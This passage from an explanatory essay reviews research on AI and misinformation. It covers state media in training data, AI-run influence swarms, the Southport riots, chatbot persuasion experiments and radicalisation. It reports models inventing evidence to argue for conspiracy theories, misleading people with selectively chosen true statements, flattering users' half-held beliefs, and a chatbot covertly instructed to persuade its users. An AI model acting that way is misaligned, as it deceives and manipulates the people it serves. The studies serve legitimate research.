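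The evidence is stronger that ordinary state media influence models through training. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) found that at least 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large open training collection matched state-coordinated news. When the researchers trained a small Llama model further on as few as 6,400 such documents, its answers in Chinese about China's politics became more favourable to the government nearly 80% of the time. Commercial models also described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Messing (2026), one of the researchers, repeated the comparisons on newer models and found the same pattern.

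The experiment shows that enough one-sided text can change a model's answers, although favourable answers aren't necessarily false, and the Chinese government wrote most of this material for its own citizens, not for AI models. Pravda may find it harder to change models' answers in English, where it competes with far more independent journalism than state media do in Chinese.

### One operator, thousands of accounts

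The propaganda campaigns described so far used AI mainly to write. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which *Science* published in 2026, warn that AI agents could soon run most of a campaign themselves. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that:

- keep the same identities and remember past interactions;
- work towards shared goals while varying what they write;
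- adapt to people's responses as they happen;
- need little human supervision;
- can operate on several platforms.

Older bots were easier to catch because they posted the same text at the same time. AI agents with different styles and schedules would be harder to detect this way. They could also test many versions of a message and spread the one that attracted the most engagement. After months of chatting about fishing or childcare, an account could start bringing up politics with people who had come to trust it.

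The main danger Schroeder and colleagues describe is false consensus. People often judge a claim partly by how many others seem to accept it, which is reasonable if those people reached their views independently. When a hundred people independently estimate something and have no shared bias, the error in their average is typically about a tenth of one person's error, because their mistakes mostly cancel out. If one operator controls a hundred accounts, the operator's mistakes don't cancel out, but readers still see what looks like a hundred people agreeing.

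Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms respond. The measured effects of real campaigns are much smaller. The Internet Research Agency's 2016 posts reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. On Twitter, however, 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute these results partly to the limits of human staff, limits that AI might remove. But if a campaign keeps reaching the same small group, producing more posts may only increase how many that group sees.

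More recent campaigns have used AI and still struggled to find an audience. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write posts against American data centres and tariffs. Most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no response. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers operators who promoted a fake research institute and asked ChatGPT to hide signs that they were Russian. Their posts typically got few views, although their Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

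Neither case was a swarm as Schroeder and colleagues define it, because people were still requesting posts and planning the work. OpenAI can see only campaigns that use its own models, and it notes that Chinese operators' strategy is to favour models they can run themselves. The best-run campaigns may also have gone undetected. So far, there is good evidence that AI helps campaigns produce content, but little that it helps them reach or persuade more people.

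### The sceptical case

Soon after ChatGPT's release, Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They considered the worries that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more personalized.

False content was already plentiful before AI, so supply did not limit its spread. People have limited attention and most give little of it to misinformation, so a thousand more false articles will mostly compete with those already online. Propagandists could also write convincing lies without AI, and a rough fake that looks authentic is sometimes more useful than a polished one. On personalised messages, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown* summarises the argument that AI barely improves targeting systems, and that targeting has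 limited effects because most recipients ignore the messages.

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, found that average exposure to misinformation is low and that a small group, strongly motivated to look for it, accounts for much of the exposure. They also reject the idea that algorithms are largely responsible, which fits the YouTube browsing records. By contrast, a commentary in the same issue of *Nature*, cited in Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away ‘Fake News’*, called misinformation a bigger threat to democracy than people think.

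With more than a billion people now using AI, the argument about supply has held up best. It fits OpenAI's cases well, because the operators could produce as many posts as they liked but could not make people read them.

The argument about attention is weaker for chatbots. A false claim in a post has to compete with everything else in a feed, but someone who asks a chatbot a question is already waiting for the answer. That person usually gets one answer instead of a page of competing links.

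Exposure to misinformation may also be less concentrated than it was. Budak and colleagues reviewed research on online platforms, where a small group seeks out false stories. But anyone can ask a chatbot about the news, and search engines show AI summaries to people who didn't ask for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a billion people each ask an AI about one news story a month, one story in a hundred is false, and the AI fails to correct it a quarter of the time. Then 2.5 million people would get a bad answer every month, most of them outside the small group.

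Even so, the sceptics' conclusion could be true without this premise. If those people would otherwise have used a search engine that misled them more often, AI has reduced their exposure to misinformation. NPR's results suggest that this may be true of chatbots but not of AI summaries.

The argument about personal messages now looks the most doubtful. It was based on targeted messages that people could ignore, but a chatbot can answer people's objections in a conversation they chose to have.

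Whatever the average exposure, a false story that most of the country ignores can still bring several hundred people onto the same street.

### The riots after the Southport killings

On 29 July 2024, 17-year-old Axel Rudakubana stabbed three girls to death at a dance class in Southport, a town in north-west England. He was born in Cardiff to Rwandan parents, but before a judge allowed his name to be released, people online claimed that the attacker was "Ali Al-Shakati", a Muslim asylum seeker who had arrived by boat the year before. This story was reaching millions of people within about nine hours of the killings, according to Dsouza's *How Platform Design Amplified Misinformation in the Southport Attack Aftermath*.

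The next day, rioters in Southport threw bricks at police, set vehicles on fire and injured 39 officers, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. Riots followed in other English towns and cities, and crowds attacked mosques and buildings housing asylum seekers.

It is still unclear who invented the false name. Many accounts trace it to Channel3Now, a website that looked like an American news outlet, but ABC News' *Online misinformation is fueling tensions over the Southport stabbing attack* describes the site only as one of the first to report it. For the BBC's *The real story of the news website accused of fuelling riots*, a reporter traced people in Pakistan, Canada and the United States who were linked to the site, and found what looked like a business that collected crime news to make money on social media. Some people had suspected Russia, but the reporter found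 no evidence of a link to the Russian state. Someone who claimed to be from the site's management called the false name an error.

AI may have helped Channel3Now publish the story. In February 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, reported that the site's founders had used a service that advertised AI-generated content as a source of passive income. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* adds that the site used AI to repackage articles and make them look more credible. The headline of Regent (2026), *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit*, overstates this evidence. These findings don't show that a model made up the name, because a site that uses AI to rewrite articles could have copied it from a person's post. The Turing Institute concluded only that AI-generated misinformation "played a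 role".

The evidence about the algorithms is better. *From rumours to riots*, an analysis by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found that TikTok suggested "Ali al-Shakati arrested in Southport" to people who searched for the town's name. TikTok was still doing this eight hours after police had said the name was false. NBC Chicago reports that X listed the name as a trending topic. These systems amplified the claim by showing it to people who had asked only about Southport, but neither finding shows how many people first learned the name this way. Estimates of the claim's total audience also differ widely. The Independent counted at least 420,000 views of posts with the false identity, far fewer than Dsouza's estimate of millions.

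The case that AI-generated images started the riots is much weaker, despite the title of a London School of Economics video, *How fake AI images sparked the Southport riots* (2025). A related article, *The X factor* (Lopes Buarque, 2026), examined posts from two X accounts and found a connection between algorithms, false news and racist conspiracy theories. The posts can show what the accounts published, but not what the rioters saw. The false name was already spreading on the evening of the killings, and the first riot came the next day. To have started that riot, the images would have had to reach the rioters within about a day and affect them more than the written claim did. They could more plausibly have encouraged the later riots.

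Even the false name may not have been necessary for the riots. Logically Facts (2024), a fact-checking organisation, found that Channel3Now had exploited hostility to immigrants that was already common online. The riots continued for several days after the judge allowed the press to name Rudakubana. Either many rioters never saw or believed the correction, or their anger did not depend on who the attacker was. In the second case, removing the false story on the first evening might have made the first riot smaller without preventing the others.

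## Can AI persuade people of things that are false?

A chatbot can respond to a reader's doubts about a false claim, which a post can't do. The best-known early test of this ability, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), used it to make people's beliefs more accurate. People who believed a conspiracy theory described it and gave their evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds, while a control group talked to the model about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average among those who discussed it, and the effect lasted at least two months.

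The experiment suggests that many people who believed conspiracy theories had never heard a good answer to their own reasons. An influential view in psychology had been that facts would do little against these theories because they meet emotional needs. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker checked claims from the answers given in the experiment and rated 99.2% of them true and none false.

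In 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, warned readers about errors in it. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and released a dataset with stray rows, as Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. In their corrected data from September 2026, which cover 2,044 believers, belief still fell by about 20% and the effect lasted two months. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own. Similar dialogues have since worked against antisemitic conspiracy theories (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*) and against theories that were still emerging (Uko, 2026, *Purpose-built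 chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*).

Whether a chatbot could talk people into a conspiracy theory as easily as out of one depends on why it is persuasive. If it persuades people because its claims are true, it should be less persuasive when its claims are false.

### Why a conversation persuades

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes conversational AI persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model trying to change their minds, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared these participants with people who had no persuasive conversation.

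A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for the larger GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Giving the models personal information, such as a participant's age, party and stated reasons, increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. This supports the sceptics' view that targeting adds little.

The researchers also gave the models different strategies. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to the participant's moral values did worse than having no strategy. Whatever made a model more persuasive also tended to make it produce more claims, and each extra claim that someone could in principle check was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. However, Hackenburg and colleagues did not vary the number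 of claims directly. They varied the models, training and instructions, which also change other things about an answer.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found the same pattern among human persuaders. Those who made more claims were more persuasive. The number of claims could also account for much of the AI's advantage over skilled humans, who run out of facts or have to stop to remember them.

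Claims don't have to be true to persuade people. Someone who reads twenty of them in nine minutes has no time to check them, and a made-up statistic looks the same as a real one. Fact-checks of the conversations found that 81% of the claims were broadly accurate, but the most persuasive set-ups were less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people who initially disagreed by 26.5 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

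The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than what persuades people. Telling one model to make information up did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. More usefully, among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive. Lying could still give a persuader an advantage if it makes it easier to produce more claims.

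### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared how well chatbots raise and lower belief in conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as whether the US government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. The researchers kept only people who rated the theory between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued either for or against it. Starting with undecided people made the comparison fair, because believers and sceptics differ in many ways.

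Participants could send up to ten messages. They typically wrote about 120 words in all, while the chatbot wrote between 820 and 2,580, depending on the study.

Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Belief in a theory rose by about 14 points when the model argued for it and fell by about 12 when the model argued against it. The difference between 14 and 12 could be due to chance. Belief in theories the conversation had not mentioned also moved slightly in the same direction. No group had a neutral conversation, so rating the same statement twice might account for a small part of each change, but it can't explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions.

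One participant initially thought there was a 49% chance that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After the chatbot described classified documents and laboratory findings, the participant raised this to 99% and wrote that everyone needed to stand up to the people in power. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, and it is far from typical. Only 8% of those who heard the case for a theory moved 40 points or more, compared with 16% of those who heard the case against. So the chatbot more often persuaded people that a theory might have some truth in it than that it was certainly true.

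Study 2 used the ordinary GPT-4o that OpenAI offered at the time, and OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference. The model argued for conspiracy theories just as readily and raised belief by 11.9 points.

After the chatbot had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had probably misled them. A fresh copy of the model then read the conversation and rebutted the false claims in it. In Study 1 this lowered belief by 17.7 points, leaving people about 6 points below where they had started. It is reassuring that a belief formed minutes earlier could be reversed, but in ordinary life nobody reviews the conversation straight afterwards and corrects its false claims.

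People also seemed to like the misleading chatbot better. In Study 1, they rated the strength of its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the chatbot that argued against the theories, and found it more informative and less adversarial. It also increased their trust in AI more. Sycophancy may explain this, since participants had chosen theories they half believed and the misleading chatbot took their side. Study 2 gave similar results. The paper's combined analysis of all four studies reports that people rated the chatbot more highly when it argued against a theory, but this contradicts both these results and the paper's own discussion, so that sentence probably has the two groups reversed.

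### Misleading with true statements

Study 3 repeated Study 2, except that the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments instead of allowing it to invent evidence. Belief in the theories rose less, by about 4.6 points, while the chatbot that argued against them was as effective as before.

The instruction worked partly by changing the model's side. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to argue for a theory, it didn't, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it brought in accurate facts. Those conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. In the other 85%, it kept about 64% of its effect in Study 2, or roughly 7.6 points. Combining the two gives

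0.85 × 7.6 − 0.15 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3

which is close to the average that the researchers measured. The participants in Study 3 were on average 11 years younger than those in Study 2, and the researchers had not registered the analysis in advance, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

The 7.6 points are harder to dismiss because they came from a model that was instructed to tell the truth while it argued for a conspiracy theory. Costello and colleagues attribute this to *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, a chatbot could tell someone that NASA erased its original recordings of the first Moon landing and that the United States badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. Both statements are true, so a fact-checker going line by line would find no errors. But the chatbot would leave out that copies of the broadcast survive and that laboratories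 around the world have studied the Moon rocks.

Even without the accuracy instruction, most of what the misleading chatbot told people was true. In Study 1, 26.5% of its checked claims were of low accuracy when it argued for a theory, compared with 11.8% when it argued against one. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in Study 1 and 11.5 in Study 2. Selectively chosen true statements also misled Chandra and colleagues' simulated user.

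### Four newer models

In Study 4, the researchers randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four models that were among the most advanced at the time. They again allowed the models to invent evidence, but left each company's safeguards in place. The table covers the conversations in which the researchers told the model to argue for the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it did so | False claims, as a share of those on its side | Change in belief |
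|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 openly refused in 15.6% of conversations. In another 62.5%, it ignored its instructions and argued against the theory, so the people it was supposed to convince became more sceptical. A company can evidently build a capable model that is hard to use for this purpose. The other three companies had not done so, although they presumably all had rules against deception.

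Among the three models that complied, the one that made the fewest false claims raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many other ways, but the result fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that lies add little to persuasion.

Across all four studies, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade. More educated people were slightly more resistant. Age, religion and politics made no reliable difference, which is a little surprising given how many conspiracy theories have a political side.

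### Believing a theory without posting it

In Study 4, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory, before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Nobody published the posts, because the researchers did not want to put more conspiracy theories online.

When the chatbot argued against a theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. When the chatbot argued for the theory, all three models raised belief by at least 16 points, but people's willingness to post in favour rose by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok. Neither rise was clearly distinguishable from chance, and Gemini produced no detectable change.

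Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public than in private because a false post could damage their reputation. That would explain why the gap appeared even among people whose beliefs had not moved towards the chatbot's position. The case against a theory apparently made posting it feel risky to some of them.

This caution should slow the spread of a false belief, at least among people who are still unsure of it. It does less to protect the person who holds the belief, because his friends can't argue with a theory he keeps to himself, and the belief can lead to harm even if he never posts about it.

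### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a particular subject with a chatbot. Outside a study, most people ask chatbots about everyday things such as recipes and spreadsheets. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how much a chatbot changes people's views when it can try to persuade them only if a chance comes up in conversation.

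Researchers built a chatbot with web search, image generation and most other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of the voters into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a policy under which the government pays everyone a regular sum. It did so only when the subject fitted naturally, such as when someone asked about jobs or the effects of AI. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, but one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

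Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. If people had voted on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments would have changed the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

The main obstacle was that basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page to increase the low exposure.

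Rarity doesn't account for everything, though. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised the share of people who had at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives an estimate for the people who actually received the message:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those who gave it few, but they were no more persuaded. Passing mentions may be too brief to persuade people much. Sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that people are persuaded more when they are given more argument.

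The researchers asked people for their views straight after the open conversation, which favours it in this comparison. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first study, between 36% and 42% of a conversation's effect remained a month later. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, about 8 would remain, still far more than 1.

Users of the hidden persuader also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that made its chatbot argue harder would probably have more effect but lose more customers. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that assign people to conversations overstate the political risk, because users outside an experiment don't have to sit through a chatbot's argument.

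That seems right for a company that wants to shift public opinion on a tax or an election. The experiment also used basic income, an issue on which few people have firm views, which should have made persuasion easier. But people can reasonably support or oppose basic income, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about false beliefs. The chatbot also had to find an excuse to raise its subject, whereas the employee who is convinced that his manager is plotting against him raises the subject himself every evening.

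### People outside the trials

The trials provide the least evidence about the people researchers worry about most. Costello and colleagues excluded everyone who was already sure their theory was true, and none of their participants was a known extremist. The 2024 study included committed believers, but it only tested whether a chatbot could talk them out of their beliefs. It found that even deeply held beliefs could weaken, but didn't test how easily a chatbot could strengthen them. Convinced believers also have less room to increase their ratings on a scale that stops at 100. They might still become angrier or more willing to act, which a rating of whether the theory is true wouldn't measure.

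The conversations were also short. In Costello and colleagues' studies, the median length was between five and ten minutes, but the 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues collected exchanged an average of more than 20,000 messages each with their chatbots. Velez and colleagues' experiment lasted much longer than the others, but they paid participants, who knew they were in a study, to have at least ten conversations a week. People who choose to talk to a chatbot for months may trust it more than those participants did, or may get bored of it.

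In every one of these trials, someone told the model which conclusion to argue for. Most people who use a chatbot aren't talking to one that has been secretly instructed to persuade them. If the model misleads them, sycophancy is the more likely cause. A sycophantic chatbot tends to agree with its user instead of arguing for a set conclusion, so it may persuade less in any ten minutes than the chatbots in the experiments. But its user has picked the topic, enjoys the answers and has no reason to stop, so it would rarely lack openings, which is why Velez and colleagues' chatbot failed.

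## When does a belief lead to action?

Most people who have extreme thoughts never act on them. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) cites research in which about 45% of college students reported suicidal thoughts but only 5% had attempted suicide. In another survey, as many as 91% of students reported thoughts of killing someone.

How readily a belief leads to action depends on the act. Violence is illegal, dangerous and repugnant to most people, so a belief that seems to justify it usually isn't enough to make someone commit it. But a woman who stops taking her blood pressure tablets on a chatbot's advice has no such resistance to overcome. Experiments that measure only belief may therefore be a better guide to harm from bad medical advice than to harm from extremism.

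### The two pyramids

The psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko describe political radicalisation as two separate pyramids, one of opinion and one of action. Both narrow towards the top because fewer people reach the higher levels.

| Level | Opinion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Feels a personal duty to use violence for the cause | Attacks civilians |
| Upper middle | Thinks violence for the cause is justified | Breaks the law for the cause |
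| Lower middle | Believes in the cause but does not justify violence | Takes part in legal activism |
| Base | Does not care about the cause | Does nothing for it |

A person can be high on one pyramid and low on the other. Many people hold radical opinions and do nothing. Others join a violent group to be with a friend, gain status or escape their problems, and may adopt its ideas only later. People can also skip levels, so the levels are not stages that everyone goes through.

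McCauley and Moskalenko base the model on their estimate that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. In polls, at least 5% of Muslims in Britain and the United States said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. That comes to about 50,000 adults in each country, while perhaps hundreds took part in jihadist action. ProSocial World's *Extremist violence has its roots in morality not ideology* reaches the same percentage by comparing about 100,000 American Muslims who hold such opinions with fewer than a thousand whom the authorities regard as security threats.

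The estimate is rough, because answering a poll requires no commitment and a person the authorities consider a threat may never attack anyone. But even if it is off by a factor of five, the great majority of people with radical opinions do not act on them.

The polls also count everyone who thinks violence can be justified, not only the smaller number who feel a personal duty to commit it. That smaller group may act much more often. If so, a chatbot that convinced one person that he must act could do more damage than one that gave a hundred people some sympathy for the cause. Measuring the average change in opinion would not reveal this difference.

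### Who becomes violent?

The best way to find out what turns belief into violence is to compare violent and non-violent people who share a cause. McCauley and Moskalenko describe a 2010 study that compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 non-violent Muslims who held radical views. Both groups distrusted their governments, hated Western foreign policy and felt somewhat excluded from society. The non-violent radicals were more likely to have jobs, to have been to university and to have joined political protests. The terrorists had a shallower understanding of Islam, and many came from circles of friends in which violence brought status. The samples were small, but in this comparison peers seem to have mattered more than ideology.

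A study of 172 people involved in jihad against the West also found that friends and relatives were central to how they became involved. Personal grievances, such as a wish to avenge a relative, matter too. People who have lost a job, a partner or a home may be more open to new people and ideas, because they have fewer old ties left.

The role of mental illness depends on whether the attacker belongs to a group. By 1981, researchers had concluded that mental illness was no more common among terrorists than among other people from similar backgrounds. McCauley and Moskalenko think many lone attackers are different and resemble school attackers and assassins. These people typically have a grievance, few social ties, experience with weapons and mental health problems, especially depression.

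The psychologists also describe a rarer type of lone attacker who is mentally healthy and has friends, but feels unusually strong sympathy for victims of some injustice. They acknowledge that this type is a problem for their model, because these people's radical opinions, combined with strong emotion, do seem to lead to violence.

Even a determined person needs the means and an opportunity to act. Humam al-Balawi posted jihadist threats online for months but did not act on them until after Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He later carried out a suicide bombing at a CIA base in Afghanistan.

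A chatbot could affect some of these conditions by keeping a grievance alive or by providing company to someone who has lost touch with his friends. It can't replace a personal tie to someone who has already joined a militia, such as a brother, and it may make someone less dangerous if it keeps him at home. The overall effect is unknown, because researchers have measured AI's effect on action only for much milder acts.

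### AI that asks people to act

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each participant talked to a chatbot for about seven minutes. Most of the chatbots had hidden instructions to get the participant to sign a real petition on a cause such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty or the treatment of pigs. A control group discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling. Everyone could then sign the petition by entering their name and email address on a website, and could direct some money to the organisation behind it.

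The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also increased donations, by about 8 pence per person in the first experiment. Akbulut and colleagues had found more signatures but no detectable rise in donations, so the effect on giving seems to depend on how the experiment is set up.

The researchers then checked whether the chatbots that changed people's opinions most also produced the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of AI model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

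Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for raising support for the petitions, as it had been in Hackenburg's 2025 study of political persuasion. But it increased signing by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight strategies. Helping people plan when and how they would act increased signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies increased it by 23.7.

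These results weaken the case for using opinion studies to predict behaviour. A chatbot that changes beliefs twice as much as another may not cause more harmful acts, and one that changes nobody's mind could still get people to act on what they already believe. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. If the same is true of extremism, the people to worry about most would be committed believers, whom most trials of persuasion towards false beliefs leave out.

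Belief and action may still be related despite the lack of correlation. Fifteen or eight conditions are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. All eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which left little variation to correlate with opinion. And the researchers compared averages across conditions, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign.

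### Raising money for charity

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and several of the same colleagues compared AI with people who persuade strangers for a living. They hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm at £140 an hour. In one experiment, 19 canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers, tried to change people's views on political issues by text chat. The canvassers moved opinions 6.9 percentage points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI moved opinions 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

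In another experiment, 18 canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 asked people to donate to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Each person could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The AI clearly had the larger effect, but the exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

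The canvassers normally talk to people in person, so typing probably put them at a disadvantage. The effects also faded. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the same people another £1 and could no longer detect any effect of the original conversation on how much people donated. In the earlier experiments, the AI's effect on political opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

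Donating is a poor stand-in for violence. It is legal and cheap, most people approve of it, and in the experiment it took a few seconds. An attack may take weeks to prepare, which leaves time for the effect of a conversation to fade or for the person to change their mind. The attacker could also be killed or imprisoned, and has to be willing to hurt someone.

Violence is also far rarer than donating, which makes it hard to extrapolate from one to the other. Suppose, as a simplification, that people's willingness to do something follows a bell curve and that they act once it passes a threshold. If half of them would donate anyway, a conversation that increased everyone's willingness by a tenth of a standard deviation would raise that share to 54%. If one person in a million would commit an attack anyway, the same increase would raise the rate to about 1.6 in a million. That would be a serious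 increase in violence, but no experiment the size of the donation study could detect it. The study also can't show whether a chatbot can increase anyone's willingness to commit violence.

### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

The best evidence about violence comes from older media. Geography and technical faults have sometimes given some people more access to hateful media than others for reasons unrelated to their views. Researchers can use these natural experiments to tell whether the media caused violence.

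In 1994 extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority took over the government and organised a genocide that killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. A popular radio station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them.

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills to estimate how much violence the radio station caused. A hill can block the signal to one village but not to its neighbour. He used terrain maps and radio engineering software to calculate what share of each of 1,065 villages the signal could reach. He then compared villages within the same local district, adjusting for altitude and distance from the transmitter, so that the remaining differences in reception depended largely on whether a hill happened to be in the way.

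He measured participation by the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted for violence. Full coverage raised that number by 62 to 69% compared with no coverage. Few villages had nearly full coverage, so he estimated that the station accounted for about 10% of participation across the country, or 51,000 people.

Coverage by Radio Rwanda, the government station, had no detectable effect on violence, which suggests that the content of RTLM's broadcasts mattered, not just access to a radio signal.

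Much of the effect came from people who may never have heard the broadcasts. Better reception in villages within 10 kilometres also increased militia violence. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that about 6,000 people joined in militia violence because of reception in their own village, and another 16,000 because of reception nearby. This fits interviews suggesting that the station persuaded a few local leaders, who then recruited others.

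### Did the radio really matter?

The political scientist Scott Straus argues that popular accounts greatly exaggerate the role of the radio station RTLM in the Rwandan genocide. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, he reports that the signal probably did not cover the whole country, and that the most extreme surviving broadcasts date from mid-May onwards, after most of the killing. In 2002 he surveyed 210 imprisoned perpetrators. About 85% of those who answered the question said the radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most said that an official, another prominent person or a group of violent men had recruited them face to face.

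These findings are strong evidence against the idea that radio was the main cause of the genocide, but they are compatible with an effect of 10%. About 15% of perpetrators told Straus that radio had led them to take part. Others might truthfully have said it had not, even if the man who recruited them had been listening to it.

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, criticises Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate because it is based on where people could receive the station, not on who listened. Rwandans often listened in groups and worked on hillsides, where reception was better than in the valleys. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop listening to the station, then climbed down and told people what he had heard. A village with poor reception could therefore have had many listeners.

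This is a fair criticism, but it doesn't necessarily mean the effect was smaller. If reception measures listening inaccurately and the errors are random, the method will usually underestimate the effect of the broadcasts in a village. Only errors that follow a pattern could create an effect that did not exist. Danning suggests one possible pattern, that the terrain affected both the signal and where people chose to live.

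Danning also cites an analysis that compared whole districts and found no significant association between radio coverage and killing. But comparing districts brings back the differences that Yanagizawa-Drott was trying to remove. Reception was better in the north, for example, where fewer Tutsis lived and where the rebels who ended the genocide were advancing.

In a further test, Danning removed radio reception from Yanagizawa-Drott's statistical model and found that the model predicted the violence almost as well without it. FIRE, a free-speech organisation where Danning worked, concludes from this in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence* that radio reception is unlikely to have caused violence. That conclusion is too strong, because a factor that accounts for a tenth of participation may add very little to the predictions of a model that already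 includes the district and the terrain. Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is still credible, though the figure of 10% depends on many assumptions.

### Nazi radio

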